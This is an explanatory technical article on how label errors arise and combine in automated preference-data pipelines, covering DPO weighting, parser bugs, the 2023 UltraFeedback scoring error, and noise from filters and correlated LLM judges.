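# Auditing label errors in automated preference data pipelines

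## Preference data, automated pipelines and what counts as a wrong label

Preference data consists of comparisons between two answers to the same request. Developers use it late in training, when a language model can already write fluently and follow instructions, to teach the model which answers are better. It affects how helpful, careful or long-winded the model's answers are. People used to make most of these comparisons by hand, but pipelines of language models and ordinary software now make a large share of them, and every step in a pipeline introduces some errors.

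Preference data consists of preference pairs, each made up of a prompt and two responses, one labelled "chosen" and the other "rejected". *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?* (Yeh, Tao and colleagues, 2024) prints several pairs from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of human comparisons. In one, a user asks for side dishes to go with chicken. The chosen response lists potatoes, rice, salad and french fries, while the rejected one offers to name a few and names none. In another, a user asks what to buy a dog for Christmas. The chosen response advises the user to talk with the dog and find out what it needs, while the rejected one suggests a dog bed, a pillow and toys. Almost any reader would prefer the rejected response in this second pair. In this section, a wrong label means that the order of the two responses is reversed, even though both texts may be usable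 as training material.

### How a model learns from pairs

Most training methods rest on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that turns scores into probabilities. Suppose that every response y to a prompt x has a hidden quality score r(x, y). The probability that a person prefers response A to response B is then

P(A ≻ B | x) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)).

The probability depends only on the difference between the scores. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two points gives 88%.

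A reward model learns such scores from preference pairs. Training minimises the average of −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)) over the dataset, which falls as the chosen response's score rises relative to the rejected one's. The developer then has the language model write new answers, scores them with the reward model, and uses reinforcement learning to make high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for moving the language model too far from the model it started from.

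Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does without the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that the language model's own probabilities can serve as the score:

r(x, y) = β log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)).

Here π is the model in training, π_ref is a frozen copy from before this training, and β is a constant that controls how far π may move from π_ref. Putting this score in the Bradley–Terry formula lets the developer train directly on the pairs. Each update raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, with a weight of σ(r(x, rejected) − r(x, chosen)). The weight is 0.12 when the chosen response scores two points above the rejected one, and 0.88 when it scores two points below.

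That weighting gives wrong labels the most influence once a model has learned the right order, because the reversed pairs are then the ones that look badly misranked. *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) makes this point and also works out where training settles. If a share e of the labels is reversed at random, and people would always agree on the better response, the ideal reward model gives that response a winning probability of 1 − e. The better response still scores higher, but its lead shrinks from 2.2 points at e = 10% to 0.85 at 30%.

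### The stages of an automated pipeline

A stage is one automated component of a pipeline. The usual order is prompts, responses, judging, rewriting, parsing and filtering, though few pipelines have all six.

Prompts may come from real users, older datasets or a model. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) had a small open model write the users' side of each conversation, with a randomly drawn persona to vary the requests. They then sampled the same model twice for the final answer, which gave two candidates of broadly similar quality.

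Other pipelines make the candidates unequal on purpose. *Olmo 3* (2025), the Allen Institute for AI's technical report on a family of open models, describes pairs in which a model with 32 billion parameters wrote every chosen response and one with 0.6 billion wrote every rejected response. No judge compared the responses, so the labels rest on the assumption that the larger model did better. That assumption is safe on average, since the larger model scored 83.2 across ten benchmarks and the smaller one 35.1. The gap was narrower on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, where they scored 87.4 and 62.3. The larger model therefore failed about one IFEval prompt in eight, and the smaller one may have got some of those right.

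Where the candidates are closer, they are usually compared by an LLM judge, a language model prompted to score responses or choose between them. Banerjee and colleagues asked their judge for 32 verdicts on each pair, shuffled the order of the candidates to cancel any preference for the one shown first, and took the majority. On average, 91.9% of the verdicts on helpfulness pairs matched the majority. Repeating the comparison reduces random variation but doesn't correct a consistent bias, such as always favouring the longer answer. Laboratories also mix methods. According to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), the preference data for Olmo 3 included 125,000 strong-against-weak pairs, 125,000 pairs judged by GPT-4.1 and 10,000 multi-turn pairs.

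Rewriting stages edit existing drafts. The pipeline in *A Dataset for Dynamic Human Preferences for Vision Language Models* (2026) has one component that checks each generated prompt against a list of known faults and another that repairs the faults found. An edit can also make a correct label wrong. In *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026), a rewriting step was meant to make rejected responses look better without improving their substance. In one case it improved the substance too, so the rejected response became better than the chosen one, and only a later check removed the pair.

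Parsing can do the most damage of any stage. A parser is ordinary code that turns the judge's written verdict into a label. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) reports that about 24% of one judge's verdicts could not be parsed, compared with almost none of another's. Those failures were visible, but Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, describe a silent one in a project that graded quiz answers. Their parser checked for the word CORRECT before INCORRECT, and because INCORRECT contains CORRECT, it labeled every "incorrect" verdict as "correct". The first run gave 190 correct answers, no incorrect ones and 100% initial accuracy for a very small model. The researchers noticed the bug because this result was impossible, but the totals would have looked ordinary if it had affected only a tenth of the verdicts.

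A filter discards pairs instead of changing their labels. In *PADMÉ* (2026), which builds test data for judges of AI agents, filtering raised the agreement between the automatic labels and a human majority from 73.3% to 84.6%. But of ten pairs that one of the filters discarded, eight had labels that the human majority supported.

Laboratories accept these risks mainly because automated labels are cheaper. Banerjee and colleagues estimate that a human comparison costs about $1.30, while an automated pair costs $0.0102 for helpfulness and $0.0194 for summarisation. A dataset of 60,000 pairs would therefore cost $78,000 with human labels and between roughly $600 and $1,200 with automated ones. In their experiments, the automated data also produced better models at every budget where they could compare the two. Human data caught up on helpfulness for two of the three base models, but only at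 $13,000, and it never caught up on summarisation.

### Noise rates and kinds of noise

The label noise rate, e, is the share of pairs in the finished dataset whose chosen and rejected responses are reversed. The stage error rate, ε, is the probability that a given stage reverses a pair that reaches it. A noise rate of 5% in a dataset of 60,000 pairs means 3,000 are reversed, regardless of which components reversed them. A filter has no stage error rate because it doesn't reverse pairs, but it changes e depending on which pairs it removes.

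The simplest assumption is that labels flip at random, with the same probability for every pair. Much of the theory uses this assumption, with a flip rate below one half (above one half, swapping every label would make the data more accurate). Real flips tend to depend on the pair. A judge makes more mistakes when two responses are nearly equal in quality, or long, or hard to read. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) models the flip probability as ε(pair) = σ(w · h + w₀), where h lists features such as the length of the responses, how predictable their text is and the gap between their scores, and the weights w and w₀ are estimated from the data.

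Systematic bias is a label flip in which the same feature pushes the label in the same direction each time. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found that LLM judges weigh answers differently from people, in some cases with undesirable biases on surface features such as response length. The parser that could not detect the word "incorrect" is another example of systematic bias.

Random and systematic label errors can produce the same noise rate but different reward models. In a dataset of 60,000 correctly labelled pairs, reversing 4% of the labels at random makes 2,400 of them wrong. Reversing 80% of the labels among 3,000 pairs of one kind, such as those where the better response is the shorter one, also makes 2,400 wrong, so the noise rate is again 4%. In the random case, by the result of Wang and colleagues, an ideal reward model still gives the better response a 96% chance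 of winning in every pair. In the second case, if the model can recognise the affected kind of pair, it gives the better response only a 20% chance there, so it learns to prefer the worse response in one pair in twenty.

### Wrong according to whom

An audit counts a label as wrong when it disagrees with the reference label, which is the label treated as correct, usually a careful human judgement. Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, similarly define noisy preferences as those that disagree with a ground truth, such as the view of domain experts, and put the usual share at 20–40%.

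Estimates of label error in HH-RLHF depend heavily on the reference used to check the labels. Yeh and colleagues compared the labels with the scores of eight reward models, most of which disagreed with the label on about 26% of the pairs. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, ran error-detection software over individual responses and flagged 39%. (The same software flagged 6% of UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset with AI-made labels.) *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro to check randomly drawn test pairs and reported that 18.4% were labelled wrongly. These works did not examine the same portions of the data, but much of the spread comes from the choice of reference. When *First-Order In-Context Shapley* added two more AI arbitrators, any two of the three agreed on only 60–68% of the pairs,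 and the number of confirmed errors fell from 191 with Gemini alone to 38 when all three had to agree.

Careful people also disagree. *Human or Synthetic?* reports that two of its researchers labelled the same 50 comparisons for each task and agreed on 80% of the helpfulness comparisons but only 60% of the summary comparisons. If one researcher's summary labels had been used as the reference, the other's careful labels would have had a noise rate of 40%.

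Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025), in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, separate annotation errors, such as a misread instruction, a misclick or a faulty interface, from human label variation, their term for legitimate differences of view. Better instructions reduce the errors but not the variation. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, measured how common the variation is. Annotators diverged on 39% of the pairs in one dataset and 24% in another, and over 75% of the disagreements involved matters such as length, complexity or an ambiguous request. For example, one prompt asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift, and the two responses were 356 and 53 words long. An annotator could prefer either one without making an error.

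Yeh and colleagues examined labels that all eight reward models and a majority of fresh annotators opposed, and traced 64% of them to plain mislabelling, compared with 2% for pairs on which the annotators split. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) goes further and argues that many annotation responses express no real preference. If so, those pairs have no correct order to recover.

An audit checks a sample of pairs against reference labels, and it needs a rule for contested pairs before it starts. Suppose a quarter of the 60,000 pairs are matters of taste and 3% of the rest are plainly reversed. A reviewer who counts only plain errors finds a noise rate of about 2%, while one who also judges the contested pairs by personal taste, and disagrees with half of their labels, gets almost 15%. Reviewers also make mistakes, which distort the count further.

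### What a random sample can tell

Checking all 60,000 pairs by hand would take as much work as labelling them by hand, so an auditor checks a sample. If every pair has the same chance of selection, the share of wrong labels in the sample tends to be close to the share in the whole dataset, and probability theory gives the likely size of the gap. Ten wrong labels in a random sample of 200 pairs suggest a noise rate near 5%, give or take about three percentage points. That margin depends on the number of pairs checked and hardly at all on the size of the dataset, as long as the sample is a small part of it.

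*SynthAVE* (2026), for example, estimates that 97.9% of the released labels in an e-commerce dataset are right, with a 95% interval from 96.7% to 99.0%. A sample with no wrong labels is also evidence of a low noise rate, though weaker evidence than it may seem. If 5% of labels were wrong, a random sample of 60 pairs would still contain no wrong labels about one time in 22. Finding no errors in 60 pairs is therefore fair evidence against a noise rate of 5% but very poor evidence against a rate of 1%.

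All of this depends on the sample being random. In *First-Order In-Context Shapley*, Gemini judged 31.5% of the pairs that a detection method had flagged as suspicious to be wrong, compared with 18.4% of random pairs. Flagged pairs are useful for finding errors to repair, but using their error rate as an estimate for the whole dataset would overstate the dataset's rate by a factor of 1.7.

A developer who trains on automated preference data therefore has to work out how the error rates of the separate stages combine into the noise rate of the finished dataset, since a later stage may correct an earlier mistake, add its own or discard the pair. The developer also has to work out how many pairs someone must check against reference labels to establish with enough confidence that the noise rate is below a stated limit.

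## The UltraFeedback scoring error of 2023

UltraFeedback is a large public preference dataset scored by GPT-4. In November 2023, staff at the data-annotation company Argilla reported that some of its worst responses had the highest possible score. The known cases made up less than 1% of the responses. But developers trained on pairs built by picking the highest-scored response to each prompt, so the error could affect about 3% of the pairs.

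### From prompts to pairs

For *UltraFeedback*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) took 63,967 prompts from six public datasets. For each prompt, they drew four models at random from a pool of 17 and collected one response from each, for a total of 255,864 responses. The pool ranged from GPT-4 and Google's Bard to small open models such as Alpaca-7B. It also included several sizes of the same model family, so that a particular writing style would not always go with good or bad answers.

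GPT-4 then assessed the responses in two passes. In one, it compared all four responses to a prompt and rated each from 1 to 5 for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, with a reason for each rating. In the other, it saw a single response, wrote a critique with advice on how to improve it, and gave it an overall score. *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* (2026) reprints the prompt for this pass, which specifies a score from 1 (worst) to 10 (best).

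DPO needs pairs, so the developers of Zephyr, a chat model with 7 billion parameters, reduced each set of four scored responses to two, according to *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024). According to *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice for Direct Preference Optimization-based LM* (2025), they labeled the response with the highest overall score as chosen and drew the rejected one at random from the other three. This rule did not use the four aspect ratings. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) reports that the resulting dataset had 61,100 training pairs and 2,000 test pairs.

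### How the worst responses came to score 10

Argilla found the error while studying UltraFeedback for its own software project. Its staff loaded the data into the company's annotation tool, sorted it by the score of the chosen response and found that some of the highest-scoring responses were plainly bad. When they added GPT-4's critiques to the display, they found highly negative critiques next to scores of 10. These critiques matched the poor quality of the responses, so the error was in the scores.

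On 27 November 2023 an Argilla employee with the username dvsrepo described the bug in the public code repository for Notus, a model the company was developing. The post, *Curate UltraFeedack dataset's overall_score* (dvsrepo, 2023), explains that responses with the lowest scores, 1 or less, had ended up with high ones such as 10, 8.0 or 7.5. It doesn't identify the code responsible, but these high scores are ten times 1, 0.8 and 0.75, and dvsrepo proposed dividing by ten to fix them. The likely cause is therefore a conversion step that treated any number up to 1 as a fraction of full marks. If so, the error came from the code that processed the judge's output rather than from the judge, as it did with the parser that read "incorrect" as "correct".

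Two critiques quoted in the discussion illustrate the responses that GPT-4 marked down. In one case, the model returned nothing when asked to act as a customer-service chatbot for the bank Wells Fargo. In another, it was asked for a question based on a scientific fact and offered to help with other queries instead. The bug affected the lowest scores as a class, so its effect was systematic, and training on the affected pairs would teach a model to prefer empty and evasive answers to real ones.

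### From 0.8% of responses to 3% of pairs

Argilla narrowed the problem to about 2,000 examples. If these are individual responses, they make up 2,000 / 255,864 = 0.8% of the total. But each set of four responses yields only one pair, so if each faulty response becomes the chosen one in its pair, the share of affected pairs is 2,000 / 63,967 = 3.1%. Selecting the highest-scoring response can multiply the error rate by up to the number of candidates, here four.

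The 3.1% figure rests on several assumptions:

- No prompt has two faulty responses, because two of them could spoil only one pair. This matters little. If the faulty scores fell on responses at random, the share of prompts with at least one would be 1 − (1 − 0.0078)⁴, which is still 3.1%.
- Every faulty response wins. A false 10 can at worst tie with a genuine 10, but a false 7.5 loses to any genuine 8.
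- The rejected response is better than the faulty one. Where all four models failed, the pair may have no right order to reverse.
- The reduction to pairs keeps affected prompts as often as it keeps others.

A second count in the same discussion suggests that the true figure was not far below this. Another contributor, plaguss, looked only at the best-scored response to each prompt and found about 1,800, or 2.8% of the prompts, with a score of 10 and a critique that a sentiment classifier rated as negative. This count does not have to assume that the faulty responses won, because it includes only winners. Plaguss thought that most of them, though not all, needed correcting. On this reading the 0.8% is a minimum, because the search would have missed any faulty response that was not scored highest.

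The damage also depends on whether the fault raises or lowers scores and on how the pipeline forms its pairs. The table compares the actual case with two hypothetical ones, each with 2,000 faulty scores, one per prompt.

| Fault | How the pair is formed | Reversed pairs, at most | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A very poor response gets the top score | Highest score against a random other | 2,000 | 3.1% |
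| A very poor response gets the top score | Two random responses, higher score wins | 1,000 | 1.6% |
| The best response gets the bottom score | Highest score against a random other | 667 | 1.0% |

In the second row, a random draw of two responses out of four includes the faulty one only half the time. In the third, the runner-up replaces the best response as the chosen one, but the label is reversed only if the random draw then picks the best response as the rejected one, which happens one time in three. Choosing the highest-scored response therefore does the most harm when scores are too high. This applies to ordinary scatter in a judge's scores as well as to bugs, because among four responses of similar quality, the one the judge happens to overrate becomes the chosen one.

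### Why sorting found the bug but not the noise rate

Sorting by score exposed the error quickly because it grouped the faulty cases. Dvsrepo checked a few hundred chosen responses with a score of 10 and reported that most were "totally useless" according to their critiques. If half the records at the top of a list are bad, the first five will include at least one 97% of the time. Someone reading pairs in random order, with 3.1% of them affected, would have to read 32 on average to reach the first, and might well take it for an isolated mistake.

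Plaguss also compared the scores with the sentiment of the critiques. The correlation was 0.35 across the 62,670 prompts whose best response scored about 5 or more, but −0.60 across the 9,964 whose best response scored about 9 or more, meaning that higher scores in that group went with more negative critiques. A developer could run this check without human labels on any pipeline whose judge writes both a critique and a score.

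But none of these figures is a noise rate. The share of bad responses among the scores of 10 does not cover the roughly 54,000 prompts whose best response scored lower. The search also could not find pairs where GPT-4 preferred the worse response and wrote a favourable critique to match. False scores of 8.0 and 7.5 were harder to isolate too. When plaguss looked at scores from 8 up to 10 with extremely negative sentiment, the answers seemed mostly acceptable.

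The sentiment classifier also made mistakes, such as rating the critique of the empty Wells Fargo response as 99% positive. The search therefore gives only a rough minimum for the number of affected prompts. If more than half of the 1,800 flagged responses were actually bad, the bug affected at least 900 prompts, or 1.4%. Estimating the noise rate requires a random sample, and one of moderate size would probably have included some of the affected pairs.

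### The repair

Dvsrepo planned to correct the overall scores by running the critiques through sentiment analysis, reviewing the cases with a high score but a negative critique, and dividing the false scores by ten. Argilla also reported the bug to UltraFeedback's developers and told the Zephyr team.

For its own model, Notus, Argilla stopped using the overall score and labeled the response with the highest mean of the four aspect ratings as chosen. This avoided the bug because the aspect ratings came from a different GPT-4 pass than the overall score. Ollama, a service for running language models, dates the release of Notus to 1 December 2023, four days after the bug report.

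The new rule changed the chosen response for about 50% of the prompts. The bug can explain only about 3 of those 50 percentage points. The rest arose because two sets of scores from the same judge, for the same responses, often put a different response first. Two unrelated rankings of four responses would have different winners 75% of the time. An old label can still be right when the winner changes, because the two winners may be about equally good and both better than the rejected response.

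Cui and colleagues had some evidence favouring the aspect ratings. They trained one reward model on UltraFeedback's aspect ratings and another on its overall scores, adding the same other datasets to both. The two models did about equally well on three sets of human comparisons, but on a fourth the aspect-rating model predicted 65.2% of the human choices and the overall-score model 62.0%. The researchers suggest that rating aspects separately is more precise, and that GPT-4 applies a steadier standard when it sees all four responses at once. False scores of 10 may also have contributed to the gap, if they were still in the data then.

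The bug's effect on the finished models is less clear. Argilla trained Notus with Zephyr's recipe, changing only the preference data. Argilla's *Model Card for Notus 7B v1* reports a win rate of 91.42% on AlpacaEval, a test that compares a model's answers with those of an older OpenAI model, against 90.60% for Zephyr. On MT-Bench, a test of conversation scored out of ten, Notus got 7.30 and Zephyr 7.34. These differences are small, and because half of the chosen responses changed, nobody can attribute them to the removal of the bug. Zephyr evidently became a good chat model despite the faulty labels.

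Correcting the scores doesn't correct preference pairs already built from them. A developer who downloads a paired version of UltraFeedback needs to know which scores were used to label the pairs. The same is true of larger collections that include it, such as TuluDPO, which has 272,898 pairs.

### How much of the remaining disagreement is error?

Later audits tested labels throughout the dataset and found far more disagreement than the bug could have caused. In *When Data Is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) used the reward model FsfairX to score both responses in pairs from five open datasets. In four of them (UltraFeedback, TuluDPO, ORPO and HelpSteer), the chosen response got the higher score in only 70–80% of pairs. The fifth, which pairs correct programs with deliberately broken ones, showed less disagreement.

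*Helpful or Safe?*, a study presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, re-scored 500 random UltraFeedback pairs. Skywork-Reward-V2-8B, a reward model trained without UltraFeedback, agreed with 73.0% of the labels, and another general-purpose reward model, ArmoRM-8B, agreed with 74.6%. Because the pairs were random, both figures estimate agreement across the whole dataset, each with a margin of error of about four percentage points.

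The disagreements are very unlikely to all be wrong labels, because reward models also make mistakes. If they all were, UltraFeedback's noise rate would be at least 25%, about eight times what the bug could explain. UltraRM, which Cui and colleagues trained partly on UltraFeedback, matched the human choice in 71.0% of comparisons on average across four datasets, so a disagreement rate of 25–30% is common even when people wrote the labels.

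The published agreement rates are compatible with a wide range of label noise rates, depending on how often the reward model is wrong. Skywork's model disagreed with 27% of the labels. If its mistakes are unrelated to the mistakes in the labels, the noise rate would be about 21% if the model is wrong on 10% of pairs, 12% if it is wrong on 20%, and 4% if it is wrong on 25%.

Near-ties account for another part of the disagreement. Djuhera and colleagues note that UltraFeedback sometimes gives the chosen and rejected responses the same score, which makes the label arbitrary. They found a similar level of disagreement in HelpSteer, which was scored by people and also has many pairs of similar quality. People have trouble with such comparisons too. Cui and colleagues asked three students to judge 400 pairs, 100 of them from UltraFeedback, with a tie as a third option. GPT-4 agreed with an individual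 student 59.7% of the time on average, while any two students agreed with each other only 55–58% of the time. GPT-4 agreed with the students' majority view 68.6% of the time.

The choice of standard can matter more than either of these. The ICML study also scored the 500 pairs with a part of ArmoRM that rates only safety, and those scores agreed with just 45.2% of the labels. Safety was not one of the four aspects that GPT-4 rated, and Cui and colleagues did not set out to include safety-related conversations, so these disagreements are not errors by the standard that produced the labels. Counting them as errors would imply a noise rate of 55% and that swapping every label would improve the dataset. The study concludes that the labels reflect one trade-off between helpfulness and safety. A developer who wants a different trade-off may have good reason to relabel the data.

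The disagreement rate can also understate the error rate, because a reward model and GPT-4 may share a weakness, such as a bias toward long answers, and agree on the wrong response. FsfairX is especially prone to this because its training data included UltraFeedback, so it may have learned some of the errors it was supposed to detect. Skywork's model did not have this overlap and still agreed with a similar share of labels, which suggests that the overlap didn't greatly distort the overall rate. It could still have hidden particular kinds of error.

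Djuhera and colleagues treat the disagreements as evidence that pairs were labeled in the wrong order, and one of their experiments gives this view some support. They took HelpSteer3, a newer dataset with human labels, and kept only the pairs where the reward model's ranking matched the label. Average benchmark scores rose by 0.72 points for a model based on Llama and by 0.37 for one based on Qwen. The filter therefore removed some harmful pairs, but gains this small don't show that most of the removed pairs were reversed. The filter would also have removed ties and pairs that the reward model misranked.

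The bug was clearly an error, since GPT-4's critiques contradicted the scores. For the remaining disagreement, the evidence supports a noise rate anywhere from a few percent to about 20%. Narrowing that range would require comparing a random sample of the labels with human reference labels.

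## How stage error rates combine in a four-stage pipeline

The way stage error rates combine is easiest to follow on a constructed pipeline with four stages:

1. Pair construction labels a large model's answer as chosen and a small model's as rejected. The order is wrong in 10% of pairs.
2. A rewriting model polishes the responses. In 5% of pairs this reverses the order, for example by making the rejected response better than the chosen one.
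3. Formatting code swaps the two responses in 1% of pairs.
4. An LLM judge compares the responses and discards pairs whose label it disagrees with.

### Reversals that cancel

After construction and rewriting, a pair is in the wrong order if exactly one of the two stages reversed it. If the two stages err independently, the probability of this is 0.10 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.90 = 14%. Xu and colleagues use the same reasoning for a single flip. If a label would have favoured one response with probability p, and is flipped with probability ε, it favours that response with probability (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p). Applying the same calculation to the formatting code gives 0.14 × 0.99 + 0.86 × 0.01 = 14.7%.

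The calculation is simpler in terms of the lead, meaning the share of right labels minus the share of wrong ones, or 1 − 2e. Substituting e(1 − ε) + ε(1 − e) for e shows that each stage multiplies the lead by 1 − 2ε. For any number of independent stages, therefore,

1 − 2e = (1 − 2ε₁)(1 − 2ε₂) … (1 − 2εₖ).

Here the lead is 0.80 × 0.90 × 0.98 = 0.7056, so e = (1 − 0.7056) / 2 = 14.7%.

Communications engineers use the same rule for signals that pass through several noisy links. In *Proportional Fair Coding for Wireless Mesh Networks* (2012), a bit that may flip at every hop arrives wrong only if the number of flips is odd. *Information Theory of Molecular Communication* (2016) gives the overall error rate for m identical links as e = (1 − (1 − 2ε)ᵐ) / 2, where ε is the error rate of each link. If every stage errs less than half the time, the overall error rate stays below 50% for any number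 of stages.

Two simpler calculations are common. One adds the stage error rates. The other assumes that later stages never undo an error, which gives a combined error rate of 1 − (1 − ε₁)(1 − ε₂) … (1 − εₖ).

| Rule | Constructed pipeline | Ten stages at 5% each | What the figure means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversals cancel | 14.7% | 32.6% | Noise rate if the stages err independently |
| Any error spoils the pair | 15.4% | 40.1% | Share of pairs with at least one error, if the stages err independently |
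| Simple sum | 16.0% | 50.0% | Upper limit on the noise rate, independent or not |

The first two rules differ because some pairs are reversed twice and end up correct. In a batch of 60,000, this happens to about 380 pairs. The any-error rule is better for damage that a second error can't undo. For example, if the rewriter adds a false claim to a good response, swapping the two responses later doesn't remove it.

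With three stages, the choice of rule changes the result by little more than a percentage point, which is less than the sampling error in most estimates of the stage rates. The choice has a large effect in a long chain.

### When the errors are not independent

Stages often make errors on the same pairs. Suppose that every error in the constructed pipeline falls in the harder half of the data, so the three rates there are 20%, 10% and 2%. The lead in that half is 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.96 = 0.461, so 27% of its labels are wrong. The other half has no wrong labels, and the overall noise rate is 13.5%. Clustering lowers the overall rate slightly, because more pairs are reversed twice, but it makes the labels in the harder half much less reliable.

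Errors that fall on different pairs have the opposite effect. If no pair is reversed more than once, nothing cancels and the noise rate is the full 16%. It cannot be higher, because a pair ends up in the wrong order only if at least one stage reversed it, so there can't be more wrong pairs than reversals. This argument doesn't need independence, so the sum is a limit however the stages' errors are related, unlike the any-error figure of 15.4%.

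At the other extreme, each reversal by the rewriter or the formatting code might correct a different pair that construction got wrong. The noise rate would then be 10 − 5 − 1 = 4%. The noise rate before filtering could therefore be anywhere from 4% to 16%, depending on how the errors overlap.

Even adding the stage error rates requires rates that hold for the pairs passing through the pipeline. A rewriter that reverses 5% of short, simple test pairs may reverse far more of the long ones it processes in production.

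### Errors that run mostly one way

The product formula assumes that a stage is as likely to make a correct label wrong as to make a wrong label correct. This is true of code that swaps responses regardless of whether the label is correct, but seldom of a rewriter. For instance, a rewriter meant to improve whichever response is labeled "chosen" will often widen the quality gap in a correctly labeled pair and close it in a mislabeled one.

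A 2×2 transition matrix handles this case. Let a be the probability that a stage turns a right pair wrong and b the probability that it turns a wrong pair right:

| | Right afterwards | Wrong afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| **Right before** | 1 − a | a |
| **Wrong before** | b | 1 − b |

Multiplying the shares of right and wrong pairs by this matrix gives the shares after the stage, and multiplying the matrices of successive stages gives the matrix for the whole chain. Suppose construction produces 90% right pairs and 10% wrong ones, and the rewriter makes 5% of the right pairs wrong and corrects 40% of the wrong ones. The wrong share is then 0.90 × 0.05 + 0.10 × 0.60 = 10.5% after rewriting and 11.3% after formatting. If the rewriter corrects only 1% of wrong pairs, the final wrong share is 15.1%.

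The order of the stages now matters too, although it makes no difference when every stage errs equally in both directions. With the rewriter that repairs 40%, running the formatting code before the rewriter instead of after it lowers the final error rate from 11.3% to 10.9%, because the rewriter can then repair some of the swaps.

### The judge as a filter

In the original pipeline, 14.7% of pairs reach the judge in the wrong order. A filter reverses nothing, so it needs a different rule. If it keeps a share r of the right pairs and a share w of the wrong ones, Bayes' rule gives the noise rate among the pairs it keeps:

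e′ = e·w / (e·w + (1 − e)·r).

Suppose the judge keeps r = 90% of correctly labeled pairs and w = 30% of mislabeled ones. The error rate after filtering is then e′ = 0.0442 / (0.0442 + 0.7675) = 5.4%. The filter multiplies the odds of a wrong label by w/r, here one third, so it lowers the error rate only if w is less than r.

The result depends heavily on w, the share of wrongly labeled pairs that the judge keeps. If the judge erred on 10% of all pairs, independently of errors in earlier stages, it would keep only 10% of the wrong ones. The 30% in this example assumes that wrongly labeled pairs are harder to judge than average. If the judge resembles the models that wrote and edited the responses, it may accept most of their mistakes and keep 80% of the wrongly labeled pairs.

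| Judge | Right pairs kept | Wrong pairs kept | Share discarded | Noise rate | Wrong labels in a finished dataset of 60,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errs independently of earlier stages | 90% | 10% | 21.8% | 1.9% | 1,129 |
| Finds wrong pairs harder | 90% | 30% | 18.8% | 5.4% | 3,264 |
| Shares the earlier mistakes | 90% | 80% | 11.5% | 13.3% | 7,981 |

The judge that makes the same mistakes as the earlier stages also discards the fewest pairs, so a developer who took a low discard rate as a sign of clean data would prefer the worst of these three filters.

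Keeping 30% of wrong items is realistic for a language model. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on automated checking, cites an LLM verifier that accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. A filter with those rates would cut the constructed pipeline's error rate from 14.7% to 6.5%. A preference judge may do worse, because many preference pairs have no clear right answer as mathematics problems do.

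There is also direct evidence that w rises when the checker resembles the writer. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025), 37 language models solved problems from nine benchmarks and checked their own and each other's solutions. Checkers that were better at solving problems accepted more wrong solutions when these came from themselves or their own model family. Across different families, checkers accepted more wrong solutions when the two models' solutions were more alike. The paper measures the benefit of checking as "verifier gain", the share of accepted solutions that are right minus the share of all solutions that are right. In the constructed pipeline, this gain is 9.3 percentage points for the judge that keeps 30% of wrong pairs and 1.4 points for the one that keeps 80%.

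The final noise rate also depends on where the filter runs. If the judge that keeps 30% of wrong pairs ran right after construction, it would cut the noise from 10% to 3.6%, but rewriting and formatting would then raise it to 9.1%. Running the judge last gives a final rate of 5.4%.

A filter also weakens the guarantee that the sum provides. At most 16% of the pairs that enter the judge are wrong, but in the worst case the judge keeps all of them and discards only correct ones. If it keeps 81% of the pairs, the noise rate could be as high as 16 / 81, or about 20%. The developer can compute this limit without knowing the judge's accuracy, by counting the pairs it keeps.

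### Majority votes

Many developers replace the single judge with several and take the majority verdict. If three judges each err on 20% of pairs independently, the majority is wrong on 10.4% of pairs, the probability that at least two err (3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³). If the three judges always give the same verdict, the majority still errs on 20% of pairs, and the two extra judges add expense without reducing errors.

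Real judges' errors are partly correlated. In a simple model, the three judges share a single verdict on a fraction ρ of pairs and judge the rest independently, so ρ is the correlation between any two judges' errors. The majority is then wrong on 12.4% of pairs at ρ = 0.21 and 15.8% at ρ = 0.56.

A majority vote can have a higher error rate than each of the judges voting. Three judges who each mislabel 20 of 100 pairs cast 60 wrong votes in total, and two wrong votes are enough to mislabel a pair. If every pair with any wrong votes had exactly two, the majority would mislabel 30 pairs.

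Statisticians summarise this kind of dependence with the effective number of judges, a formula borrowed from survey sampling:

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ),

where n is the number of judges and ρ the average correlation between their errors. It describes how much independent information the votes contain. As the example of wrong votes in twos shows, an average correlation can't predict how accurate the majority will be.

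### How often language models share errors

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of four-option multiple-choice questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they picked the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. Models from the same company shared wrong answers more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Using one model's answers as the answer key for others overstated the accuracy of weaker models, because a wrong answer was marked right whenever the key contained the same mistake.

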